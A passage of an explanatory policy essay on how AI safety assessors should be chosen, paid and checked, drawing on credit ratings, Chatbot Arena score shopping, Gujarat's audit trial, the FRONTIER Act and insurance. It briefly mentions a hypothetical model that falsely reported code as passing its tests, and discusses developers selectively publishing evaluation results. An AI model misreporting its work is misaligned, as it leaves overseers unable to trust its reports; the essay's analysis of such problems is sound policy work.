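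Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model also offers a reason why raters are slow to revise their ratings. In the model, a rater has to work to get an accurate answer, and nobody can see how hard it works. The best way to make it careful the first time is to pay it only if its first and second ratings agree and the borrower performs as predicted. But a rater paid this way earns nothing by correcting an early mistake, so it does no work on the revision. The best compromise pays something for a correction, but too little, so the rater is slow to admit mistakes. An AI assessor that loses clients or reputation whenever it withdraws a grade would have a similar incentive, and it would have to revise more often because AI models change so fast.

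### When a soft grade is worth the risk

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency's decision to inflate a rating. Half of all investments are good and never default, while the other half are bad and sometimes do. The agency gets a signal, usually correct, about whether an investment is good. It shows the issuer a proposed rating and collects its fee only if the issuer agrees to publish it. Some investors are sophisticated, but others trust ratings completely. The agency's reputation suffers if an investment it rated good defaults.

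An issuer won't pay to publish a bad rating, so an agency with a bad signal gains by calling the investment good when

fee > chance that the signal is right × chance that a bad investment defaults × reputation cost of a default

Suppose the fee is $1 million, the signal is right 90% of the time, 20% of bad investments default, and a default costs the agency $10 million in lost reputation. A false rating then has an expected cost of $1.8 million, which is more than the fee, so the agency stays honest. In a boom, when only 5% of bad investments default, the expected cost falls to $450,000 and the agency inflates its rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that inflation is most likely in good times, when failures are rare and more investors trust the ratings.

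A rater's honesty, like a developer's decision to report a defect, depends heavily on the chance of exposure. If a fault in an AI model takes years to cause harm, or nobody can trace the harm back to the model, a rater's fear for its reputation will do little to keep it honest.

In the model, a client that brings in more business can also expect more generous treatment. In slides for Competition Policy International, White gave two reasons why having issuers pay for ratings caused little trouble between 1970 and 1999. The agencies cared about their long-run reputations, and they had thousands of corporate and government issuers as clients, so presumably they could risk upsetting one. The market for mortgage bonds was more concentrated. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample of bonds backed by subprime loans, which are loans to riskier borrowers, in which 12 banks and other arrangers accounted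 for 80% of the business. The market for assessing leading AI developers would be at least as concentrated.

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of bonds backed by home loans between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's also rated $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations, many of which were bundles of those bonds. When borrowers stopped repaying, the agencies cut their ratings. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 8,200 such securities, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee. By 2010 Moody's and S&P had cut many of their AAA ratings, the highest grade, to junk.

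Kashyap and Kovrijnykh quote the Commission's conclusion that the issuer-pays model had "seriously undermined the quality and integrity of those ratings". The Senate subcommittee put more weight on short staffing and on rating models that left out relevant mortgage data. White blames the rules that forced investors to rely on a few agencies, and notes that the major agencies had charged issuers for decades before the crisis.

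Poor models and short staffing could explain why the ratings were wrong, but not easily why some were more generous than others. A summary of later research by the Review of Finance reports that agencies were most optimistic about whichever kind of bond earned them the most at the time. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from rating complex products such as mortgage bonds as from corporate bonds, and by 2009 this had reversed. That pattern makes it hard to dismiss payment as a cause, though it doesn't show how much of the crisis to blame on it.

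### The better of two honest ratings

Softening requires a rater that is willing to mislead, but shopping can happen even when agencies truthfully report what they find, as Skreta and Veldkamp showed in a 2009 model.

Suppose two honest raters score the same developer, and their errors are independent, average out to zero and follow a bell curve. The two scores will differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the higher one will average half of that, or 0.56 standard deviations, above the truth. If the developer asks three raters and publishes the best score, the average inflation is 0.85 standard deviations. The last column below shows the inflation on a 100-point scale if each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points.

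| Ratings obtained, with only the best published | Average inflation, in standard deviations | Average inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16.0 |

Shopping among assessors has a similar effect on certificates. If an unsafe developer has a 20% chance of passing any one assessor's review, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three.

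The inflation is proportional to the raters' errors, so developers gain most from shopping where rating is hardest. This was Skreta and Veldkamp's main concern about complex financial products, and the problem is probably worse for AI models. Developers gain less when raters make the same mistakes. If two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because both rely on the developer's model card, the average gain from a second rating falls by half, to 0.28. But the second rating is then also less useful to an honest developer that publishes both.

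Readers could correct for the inflation if they knew how many ratings a developer had obtained, but they usually know only how many it published. They may then suspect every developer of shopping for ratings, and a developer that went to only one rater has no way to prove that it didn't shop.

Bond issuers seem to shop for favourable ratings. In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Kronlund estimated which agencies were systematically generous to which companies, and found that a company's new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the generous ones. The pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating. Issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but investors demanded higher interest rates on them, which suggests they expected this.

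Professional investors can do this because they have data on thousands of earlier bonds. A hospital choosing between AI models has no comparable data, and is more likely to resemble the trusting investors in Bolton's model.

Having more raters also gives issuers more chances to shop for a favorable rating. In that model, investors can learn more from two agencies than from one, but over a wide range of conditions a market with two agencies works less well because issuers can choose between them. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested how Moody's and S&P responded as a third agency, Fitch, grew. By 2007 Fitch was rating about a quarter of the bonds in a typical industry. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

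This result is disputed, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were high for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence doesn't justify limiting AI assessment to a single firm, but it also doesn't support the common assumption that competition will make assessors more accurate.

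Bolton and colleagues considered a reform that New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, had negotiated with the three big agencies, under which issuers pay up front whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the motive to inflate ratings but does not stop shopping, since an issuer can still pay for an unwelcome rating and keep it unpublished. Preventing this requires agencies to publish every rating an issuer requests. An agency that gets the same fee whatever its rating may also put less work into getting the rating right, so Bolton and colleagues would add outside oversight of its methods.

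### Twenty-seven private tests and one public score

AI developers have already had something like the chance to shop for ratings, though the ratings measured how much people liked a model's answers, not how safe it was. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, anyone could enter a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and these votes determined each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers were privately testing many versions of a model, with no obligation to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 if the separate leaderboard for images is included.

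Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four rival models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of 10 or 11. By the arithmetic above, a developer that entered 27 identical copies and published the best score would gain about 20 points from luck alone. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but they report the results inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

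LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It called the simulations arbitrary and attributed the gap between the identical copies to statistical noise. The explanation about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer exploits that noise when it publishes only the best of several scores.

A better argument from LMArena was that people keep voting after a model's release, so a score inflated by early luck becomes more accurate. It estimated that even 50 private tests would add only about 11 points once a model had 3,000 votes, and that the gain would then shrink to zero. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It denied favouring large companies, and said that its testing policy had been public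 since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed.

Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. They disclose this, and their main recommendation would also apply to Cohere. They want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

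New votes correct for luck, but not for choosing a version because it suits the test. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If voters really prefer the second, it will keep its lead in new votes. LMArena regards such selection as a benefit, since it helps developers find their best model. On a safety test, the same process would select the version that scores highest, which may not be the safest.

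Frequent testing also gives a developer more of the leaderboard's prompts to train on. Cohere increased its share of those prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three versions instead of one. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

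The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the leaderboard's first response did not address the unpublished scores, which would have helped outsiders judge how good a developer is at building models. A set of 27 safety results would be even more revealing, because it would show whether a good score was typical or a fluke. A safety audit is too expensive to repeat thousands of times after release, so a lucky result could go uncorrected until the next audit.

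### Paying readers have favourites too

If charging the rated company causes these problems, a rater could go back to charging its readers, but readers will not pay for a grade they can see for free. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, found that an investor-pays market works efficiently if it can stop people from using ratings they have not paid for. This rules out the investor-pays model for a rating meant to inform the public, such as the AI Safety Index. A rater could instead sell its grades privately to banks or insurers, but then the public would not see them, and a developer would have less reason to worry about them.

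Readers who pay for ratings may also want a particular answer. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, for claiming not to know which bonds its subscribers owned or were betting against, when in some cases its staff did know. At least three times, someone passed the information to its founder, who was also its main analyst. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* describes an experiment by Tang, Peytcheva and Li in which graduate business students acted as analysts and rated two companies. The students gave higher ratings when they knew an important client had invested in the company, and lower ones when they knew the client was betting against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. Real analysts have more training than students but also more to lose if a client leaves.

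An investor who pays for ratings may prefer a generous one even before buying the bond. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Fazeli's explanation is that some investors want risky, high-paying bonds but must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, and a generous rating helps them get around that requirement.

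Something similar could easily happen with AI. A hospital that has built its systems around Birch's model would not want the model to get a failing grade, particularly if the hospital's insurer or regulator required a pass, but a rival developer subscribed to the same service would. An AI rater that charges its readers should therefore ask them which models they use, sell or compete with, and keep the answers from the people who decide the grades.

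It may still be better overall for readers to pay for ratings. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, a rating is less accurate when the rated firm orders it than when investors do. But investors also order ratings when the information is not worth its cost, so society may be better or worse off when investors pay.

### Rating a company for its effort

Most of the case for issuer-pays rests on access to information. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) makes a different argument, that a company may want its rating to cover things investors would not pay to know.

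In their model, a firm's value is the sum of its insider's effort and its underlying quality, which nobody can observe directly. The insider might be a founder who works hard to improve the firm but may have to sell their shares before the results are visible. The rater gets one noisy signal of effort and another of quality, and combines them into a single rating:

rating = k × effort signal + (1 − k) × quality signal

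Investors can work out how much effort the insider will find worthwhile, so they want to learn only about quality. A rater that sells to them therefore gives effort no weight (k = 0). The insider wants a rating that rises with effort, so that working harder raises the share price. A rater that sells to the firm therefore gives effort some weight. It can't give effort all the weight (k = 1), because a rating that doesn't reflect quality would give the market no new information and so wouldn't move the price.

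Suppose uncertainty about quality, measured as a variance, is three times the noise in each signal. If the rating is public, effort is highest when k is two thirds, and each extra unit of effort then raises the expected share price by 0.75. An insider with a 50% chance of having to sell early gets an average return per share of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 on each unit of effort. Under the investor-paid rating, the return is only 0.5, because effort earns a return only if the insider keeps the shares. When uncertainty about quality is large enough, a well-designed rating makes the insider work as hard as someone who never has to sell.

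An AI developer's search for defects is effort of this kind. It costs money now, and its benefits may not be visible for years. A customer choosing a model mainly wants to know how dangerous it is and might not pay extra to learn how hard the developer looked for defects. Alder, which looked hard, would willingly pay for a rating that showed this, and Birch would then have a reason to look harder.

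The model also raises a problem for grading disclosure and safety separately. Effort affects the price in the model only because the rater mixes the signals of effort and quality. If the rater published them separately, investors would use only the quality signal, and the insider would have no extra reason to work. That result depends on investors predicting effort correctly. Readers of AI ratings cannot do that, so a separate grade for effort would give them new information and should affect what they buy.

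A more serious difficulty is that Chaigneau and Sahuguet assume the rater announces its formula in advance and sticks to it. They defend this by noting that large agencies publish their methods and that regulation requires them to apply those methods consistently. AI assessors have no comparable record yet. If an assessor's formula were not fixed, a developer could press it to give effort more weight when the safety results were bad. An assessor that wants to reward effort should therefore publish its weights before it takes on a client, and someone the client does not pay should check that the assessor used them.

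## Choosing, paying and checking the assessors of AI developers

An assessor that has published its scoring weights can still go easy on a developer that might replace it. Economists tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where polluting factories in the trial no longer chose or paid their auditors. The trial is the best evidence available on the effects of that change.

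### A trial with polluting factories

In 1996 Gujarat's high court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit, and let each factory choose and pay its auditor. The state certified every audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

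In 2009 and 2010 the researchers worked with the state's pollution board on a trial covering 473 factories. By lottery, they moved 233 of these to a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever it reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
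- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy as measured by the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had not been told this might happen. They reported that 7% of readings at these factories for particulates, a form of air pollution, were over the legal limit. In the back-checks, 59% were.

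| | Factory hires its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in the trial | 240 | 233 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully at factories under the new system. The problem was therefore mostly the arrangement, not the people. A government that licenses only reputable AI assessors may still get lenient reports from them if developers hire them.

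Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or by 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Honest audits changed what factories did only where a bad result was likely to be punished. The pollution board threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

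More frequent inspections seem to have been a poor substitute. The team's project report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a parallel trial that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

### What the trial leaves open

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and one known for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned.

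Of the new system's four parts, the accuracy bonus has the best evidence of a separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported declined during the system's first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But in the second year no group had the other three parts without the bonus, and more audit firms joined the system at the same time, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump.

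About 30% of factories in each group filed no audit in a typical year. Some said the rules did not apply to them, while others preferred to risk a penalty, and there are signs that the dirtiest factories were among those that did not file. An AI developer could similarly refuse an assessor access to its most embarrassing records, and it would benefit if the rater then left it ungraded.

The reform has lasted, at least formally. According to 3ie, an organisation that funded the research, the pollution board adopted random assignment, preset fees and rechecks by academic auditors in a revised scheme dated January 2015. J-PAL adds that software has assigned auditors across the state since March 2015 and that factories pay a fixed price. 3ie's list of adopted changes does not include the accuracy bonus, the part of the reform with the best separate evidence. Neither organisation reports a later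 test of whether the audits are still accurate. Duflo and colleagues measured the effects over only two years and warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

India's national rules copy only some of this. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. They require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. An auditor's duties under the rules also include audits that a company itself assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) quotes Debadityo Sinha of Vidhi Legal, who fears that the agency overseeing the auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures".

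Parts of the Gujarat system would be hard to copy for AI. The colleges could catch a false reading because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant and everyone measured it the same way. There is no equally settled way to measure how much a model helps someone work with a pathogen, so an honest recheck may differ from an honest assessment. Assigning assessors by lottery also requires enough interchangeable assessors, and an AI assessor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for industries where getting to know a client is costly.

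### Who hires the verifier under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed American proposal, would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations (IVOs) as assessors and leave the choice of assessor to the developer. It was introduced in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford discuss a revised version, so some of the July clauses described here may have changed.

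Under the bill, a developer "shall retain" a licensed IVO if, over three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and remedies are adequate. The bill does not specify who pays the IVO, but a company that retains an assessor normally pays it.

The bill would also require a larger group of developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and it is stricter about how these auditors are paid. A developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither company could have a financial interest in the other. The sections on IVOs contain no such rule about fees and leave conflicts of interest to regulations that the department would write within 180 days, covering an IVO's funding, revenue, staff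 and leadership.

Those regulations would have to settle how an IVO can show that it is independent of the AI industry, as it must to get a licence, when its only clients for this work would be a handful of AI companies. An IVO could satisfy every rule about shareholdings and former employees and still depend financially on each client.

The standard for a pass would also leave room for leniency. An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. Two honest assessors could easily disagree, and a developer gains most from shopping around when assessors disagree. Each IVO would also propose its own methods when applying for a licence. The department would have to find those methods adequate, but some approved methods would probably be easier to pass than others.

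The rules on who sees the result are stronger. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not suppress an unwelcome report the way a bond issuer can suppress an unwelcome rating. The developer would have to publish a summary and a copy within 30 days, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets, security or public safety. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, and the department and the US attorney general could demand unredacted copies and the supporting material.

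This prevents a developer from hiding a bad report, but an IVO could still write a lenient one. Gujarat's auditors also sent their reports to both the regulator and the factory, and many of those reports were false. But Gujarat's pollution board barely read them because it did not trust them, while a federal office with few reports could study each one closely.

Two other clauses would be useful to a rater. An IVO must describe any limit on its access in its report, so readers could learn that a developer had withheld something, though redactions might hide the details. It must also issue a correction within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. An IVO reluctant to admit a mistake would therefore face a deadline, but only after it had decided that the finding was no longer valid.

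The bill covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An IVO would probably examine one of the two faults on Alder's model card, the help with a pathogen, but not the other, the false reports that code had passed its tests. A rating for ordinary customers would need another source of information about faults like the false test reports.

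### A licence that rewards warnings

The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions. It would not have to do so if the IVO had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that remedy.

This exception lets an IVO protect itself by putting in writing a serious fault that the developer refuses to fix. Without the exception, the IVO could lose its licence whether or not it had warned anyone, so a warning would annoy the client without protecting the licence.

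Whether that is enough depends on the client's power to leave. Suppose the client is worth $20 million to the IVO, the licence is worth $100 million, and a damaging report would give the client a 50% chance of moving to another IVO. Reporting the fault then costs the IVO $10 million on average. Keeping quiet costs it $100 million times the chance that the failure comes to light, so the IVO reports the fault only if it thinks that chance is above 10%. If the client could not leave, the IVO would report the fault even if that chance were tiny.

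Sections 3 to 5 of the bill cover licensing and assessment but don't specify whether a developer may dismiss its IVO. If the final regulations don't either, the exception will work worst for the faults that are least likely to become known. A public rating is also least likely to catch those faults.

The exception could also lead to too many warnings. An IVO worried about its licence might list every weakness it can think of, each with its own remedy, and leave readers to guess which ones matter. Requiring each report to rank its findings by seriousness would reduce this problem, because an IVO could hardly claim credit for a warning it had ranked near the bottom.

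Courts would do little to discipline a careless IVO. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A victim would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". There is a reasonable case for some immunity, since one large judgment could bankrupt a small assessor and few firms might enter the market without protection. But under this immunity, an IVO would have little to lose except its licence.

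### Would licences and competition be enough?

Supporters of IVOs expect licensing and competition to keep the IVOs honest. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework so far for such verification. Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, have made similar arguments for government-licensed private bodies. A government can set the required level of safety and let competing specialists work out how to test for it. An IVO with better methods should win business, and one that passes dangerous models should lose its licence.

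This argument is strongest on expertise, because a specialist firm can hire quickly and change its tests as models change. It is weaker on honesty. Auditors in Gujarat were certified and could lose their certificates, and competition pushed prices below the cost of the work. But they competed by being cheap and lenient, because their clients wanted that. Competition would improve AI assessment only if whoever chose the IVO wanted an accurate answer.

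States have considered versions of the same idea. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five IVOs. With five, the unsafe developer in the earlier shopping example would have a 67% chance of finding one that would pass it. California's SB 813 failed. An early version would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some lawsuits. This would have made a certificate more valuable and a lenient certifier more attractive.

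The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, objected in an August 2026 essay that developers would be hiring their own assessors, and it would prefer to make them buy insurance. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

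### Letting an insurer do the checking

The case for insurance is that an insurer that charges too little to cover a dangerous model has to pay when someone gets hurt, while an IVO that passes the same model may keep its fee and its immunity. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for a risky model and refuse to cover the worst ones. Liability insurance also pays for harm to people who never bought anything from the developer and so have no influence over a rating that depends on customers.

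But insurers need to estimate how often losses will happen, and the worst AI losses may be too rare for that. Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years would be 95%. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, it would be 99.5%. After ten years without a catastrophe, an insurer would therefore still have almost no evidence about which figure was right, although the higher risk justifies a premium ten times as high.

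The losses may also be too large for insurers to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. A government could require more cover, but insurers might not have enough capital to provide it. Insurance looks more promising for moderate, fairly frequent losses, such as those from coding agents that delete a customer's data, than for the catastrophes that most concern supporters of IVOs.

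A developer would also have a motive to hide faults from its insurer. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion and the premium equals the expected loss. The developer then finds a fault that raises the yearly chance of a total loss from 0.1% to 0.4%, so reporting it would raise the premium from $1 million to $4 million. An insurer can usually refuse a claim if the customer concealed a relevant fact when buying the policy. Concealing the fault therefore saves the developer $3 million in premium but lowers its expected payout by $4 million times the chance that the insurer can prove the concealment after an accident. Reporting is cheaper for the developer only if that chance is above 75%.

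An insurer could improve those odds by demanding access to test records before it sells a policy. It could also require testing, because a developer that never looked for faults would have nothing to declare. The insurer would need an expert assessor for both, and the advantage is that the insurer, rather than the developer, would choose and pay that assessor. Developers might still shop among insurers, and an insurer that underpriced rare catastrophes could look profitable for decades. Insurers are therefore more useful as one more party with a reason to check than as a replacement for assessors.

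### What only an assessor with access can find

A rater that works only from public documents cannot detect concealment. The six faults Alder published may be all it found or only half, and the rater has to give Alder the same disclosure grade either way.

An outside tester who attacks the models may find one of the six missing faults, but cannot tell whether the developer knew about it. Only internal test records, messages or staff can show that. The rater could deduct marks for every unreported fault, whether or not the developer knew about it, but its rating would then measure how well the developer searched as well as how honest it was.

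An assessor with access can compare the model card with the developer's own records. Suppose a developer ran 400 tests and is hiding six faults, each of which shows up in a different test. An assessor that picks 40 test records at random has a 47% chance of finding at least one fault. With 100 records, the chance is 82%. In the earlier example, a developer was better off reporting a defect if it thought the chance of detection was above 25%. Checking 40 records would therefore be enough to change the developer's decision if it treated hiding all six faults as a single decision.

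That calculation assumes that the records are complete. A developer that expected an inspection could leave its worst results out of the log, or ask staff to discuss them only in person. Germer's point about records made at the time therefore matters. The July bill would require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but Sections 3 to 5 would not require a developer to log each safety test as it happens. An automatic log that nobody could edit afterwards would help, and an assessor could compare it with the computing time the developer used for testing.

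In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI developers, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. A clean result at AAL-1 therefore rules out much less than one at AAL-4. If a rater published only "audited" or "not audited", developers would have a strong incentive to buy the shallowest audit.

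Auditors with deep access would see trade secrets and perhaps methods for misuse, and a leak could do serious damage. Developers would want to limit what auditors could copy, and some limits would be reasonable. Auditors could still publish a short statement on whether the company's public account of its known defects matched its internal records. The statement would reveal no dangerous details, and raters grading disclosure would have evidence they can't get from public documents.

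A developer that expects an assessor to read its files has a reason to read them first, and may find faults by doing so. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR.

### Four choices and their warning signs

Anyone setting up a system for assessing AI developers has to decide who selects the assessor, who pays it, who rechecks its work and who can dismiss it. The July bill lets the developer select the assessor but contains little about the other three decisions.

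| Choice | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat's new system | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The factory | A lottery | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed price | Not stated, but presumably the developer |
| Who rechecks? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | An IVO, if the department asks for it |
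| Who can dismiss? | The factory | Not the factory | Not stated |

Selection should come first, because an assessor chosen by the developer has a reason to be lenient even if someone else pays. A public body could draw the assessor at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and keep it in place for two or three years to give it time to learn the developer's systems. If developers keep the choice, the warning sign is that they move to whichever IVO reports the fewest serious problems. The bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on the IVO market and threats to its independence, and that report would be a good place to publish evidence of such moves.

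The government could collect a levy from developers and pay assessors a fee that it sets in advance. The bill already has the department charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and a levy for assessments would extend that idea. The assessors' fee has to cover careful work, because an assessor that charges less than its tests cost to run is probably not running all of them, as in Gujarat.

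Someone other than the original assessor should do the rechecking, on a random sample that neither the assessor nor the developer can predict. The bill lets the department order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but does not require it to order one or to use a different IVO. With so few developers, it would make more sense to repeat a fifth of the individual tests than a fifth of the audits. Honest errors in a measured figure, such as how often attacks succeed, should make it too high about as often as too low. If the errors were honest, ten rechecks in a row would all find a worse figure than the assessor had reported only about one time in a thousand. Another sign of dishonest reporting is a cluster of results just on the safe side of a threshold, which exposed Gujarat's auditors.

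Only the body that appointed the assessor should be able to dismiss it, and the assessor should be able to publish its account of any dispute. Listed companies in the United States already have to report a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the previous one. A developer that replaces its assessor soon after a critical report may have a good reason, but a rater should treat the new assessor's grade as provisional until the rater has seen the previous assessor's findings.

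## Keeping grades from drifting upward: evidence from online feedback

An assessor that a developer can neither pay nor dismiss may still grade the developer too generously. Buyers in online marketplaces often overrate sellers. Grade inflation is a rise in grades caused by softer standards rather than better performance. Marketplaces offer some of the best data on it because they hold millions of ratings along with other evidence of whether buyers were satisfied.

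Grade inflation is especially harmful to a rating meant to reward honesty, because it makes one admitted fault look worse. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and that a score of 98% put a seller in the bottom tenth. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) cites a finding that a seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. If AI developers' grades were similarly bunched near the top, Alder would have a much stronger reason to leave its six faults out of its model card.

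### How a good mark becomes a bad one

*Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) attributes the drift to raters' reluctance to harm the people they rate. Suppose an employer hires a freelancer through a website and is disappointed with the work. The freelancer would lose future jobs if given a low rating. The employer may feel bad about that or fear an angry reply, and loses almost nothing by giving a higher rating. Some employers therefore soften their ratings, and the average rises. Later employers compare freelancers and begin to treat four stars as a warning. An employer who would once have given four stars for decent work now has to give five to avoid harming the freelancer, which pushes the average up again.

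The model in a 2019 version of the paper has only two marks, good and bad. A disappointed employer gives a good mark anyway when

benefit of telling the truth ≤ share of the harm the employer feels × pay the freelancer would lose

Suppose half of all freelancers are strong and do good work 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and do good work 50% of the time. If every employer rates honestly, a freelancer with a good mark has a 64% chance of being strong, and one with a bad mark has a 17% chance. If half of the disappointed employers give good marks, that chance falls from 64% to 56% for a freelancer with a good mark. If they all do, it falls to 50%, the same as without any rating.

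In this model, a bad mark hurts a freelancer less as more employers become lenient, because the good mark it replaces is worth less. The spread of leniency therefore slows, and may stop before the marks become useless. A spiral in which low marks become more and more damaging requires a longer scale, on which four stars can change from praise to a warning. Filippas and colleagues describe this spiral but leave it out of their formal model, so the case for it depends on the data.

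### Softer standards or better work

In a large online labour market, the average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect five stars went from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings rose in all five marketplaces that Filippas and colleagues examined.

Ratings might have risen because freelancers improved, or because the website became better at matching them with employers. To find out, Filippas and colleagues used private ratings, which the website began to collect in 2013. These were less likely to inflate because the website promised not to show them to freelancers or other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they probably or definitely would not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Among those who said "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more. From June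 2014 to February 2015, private scores fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

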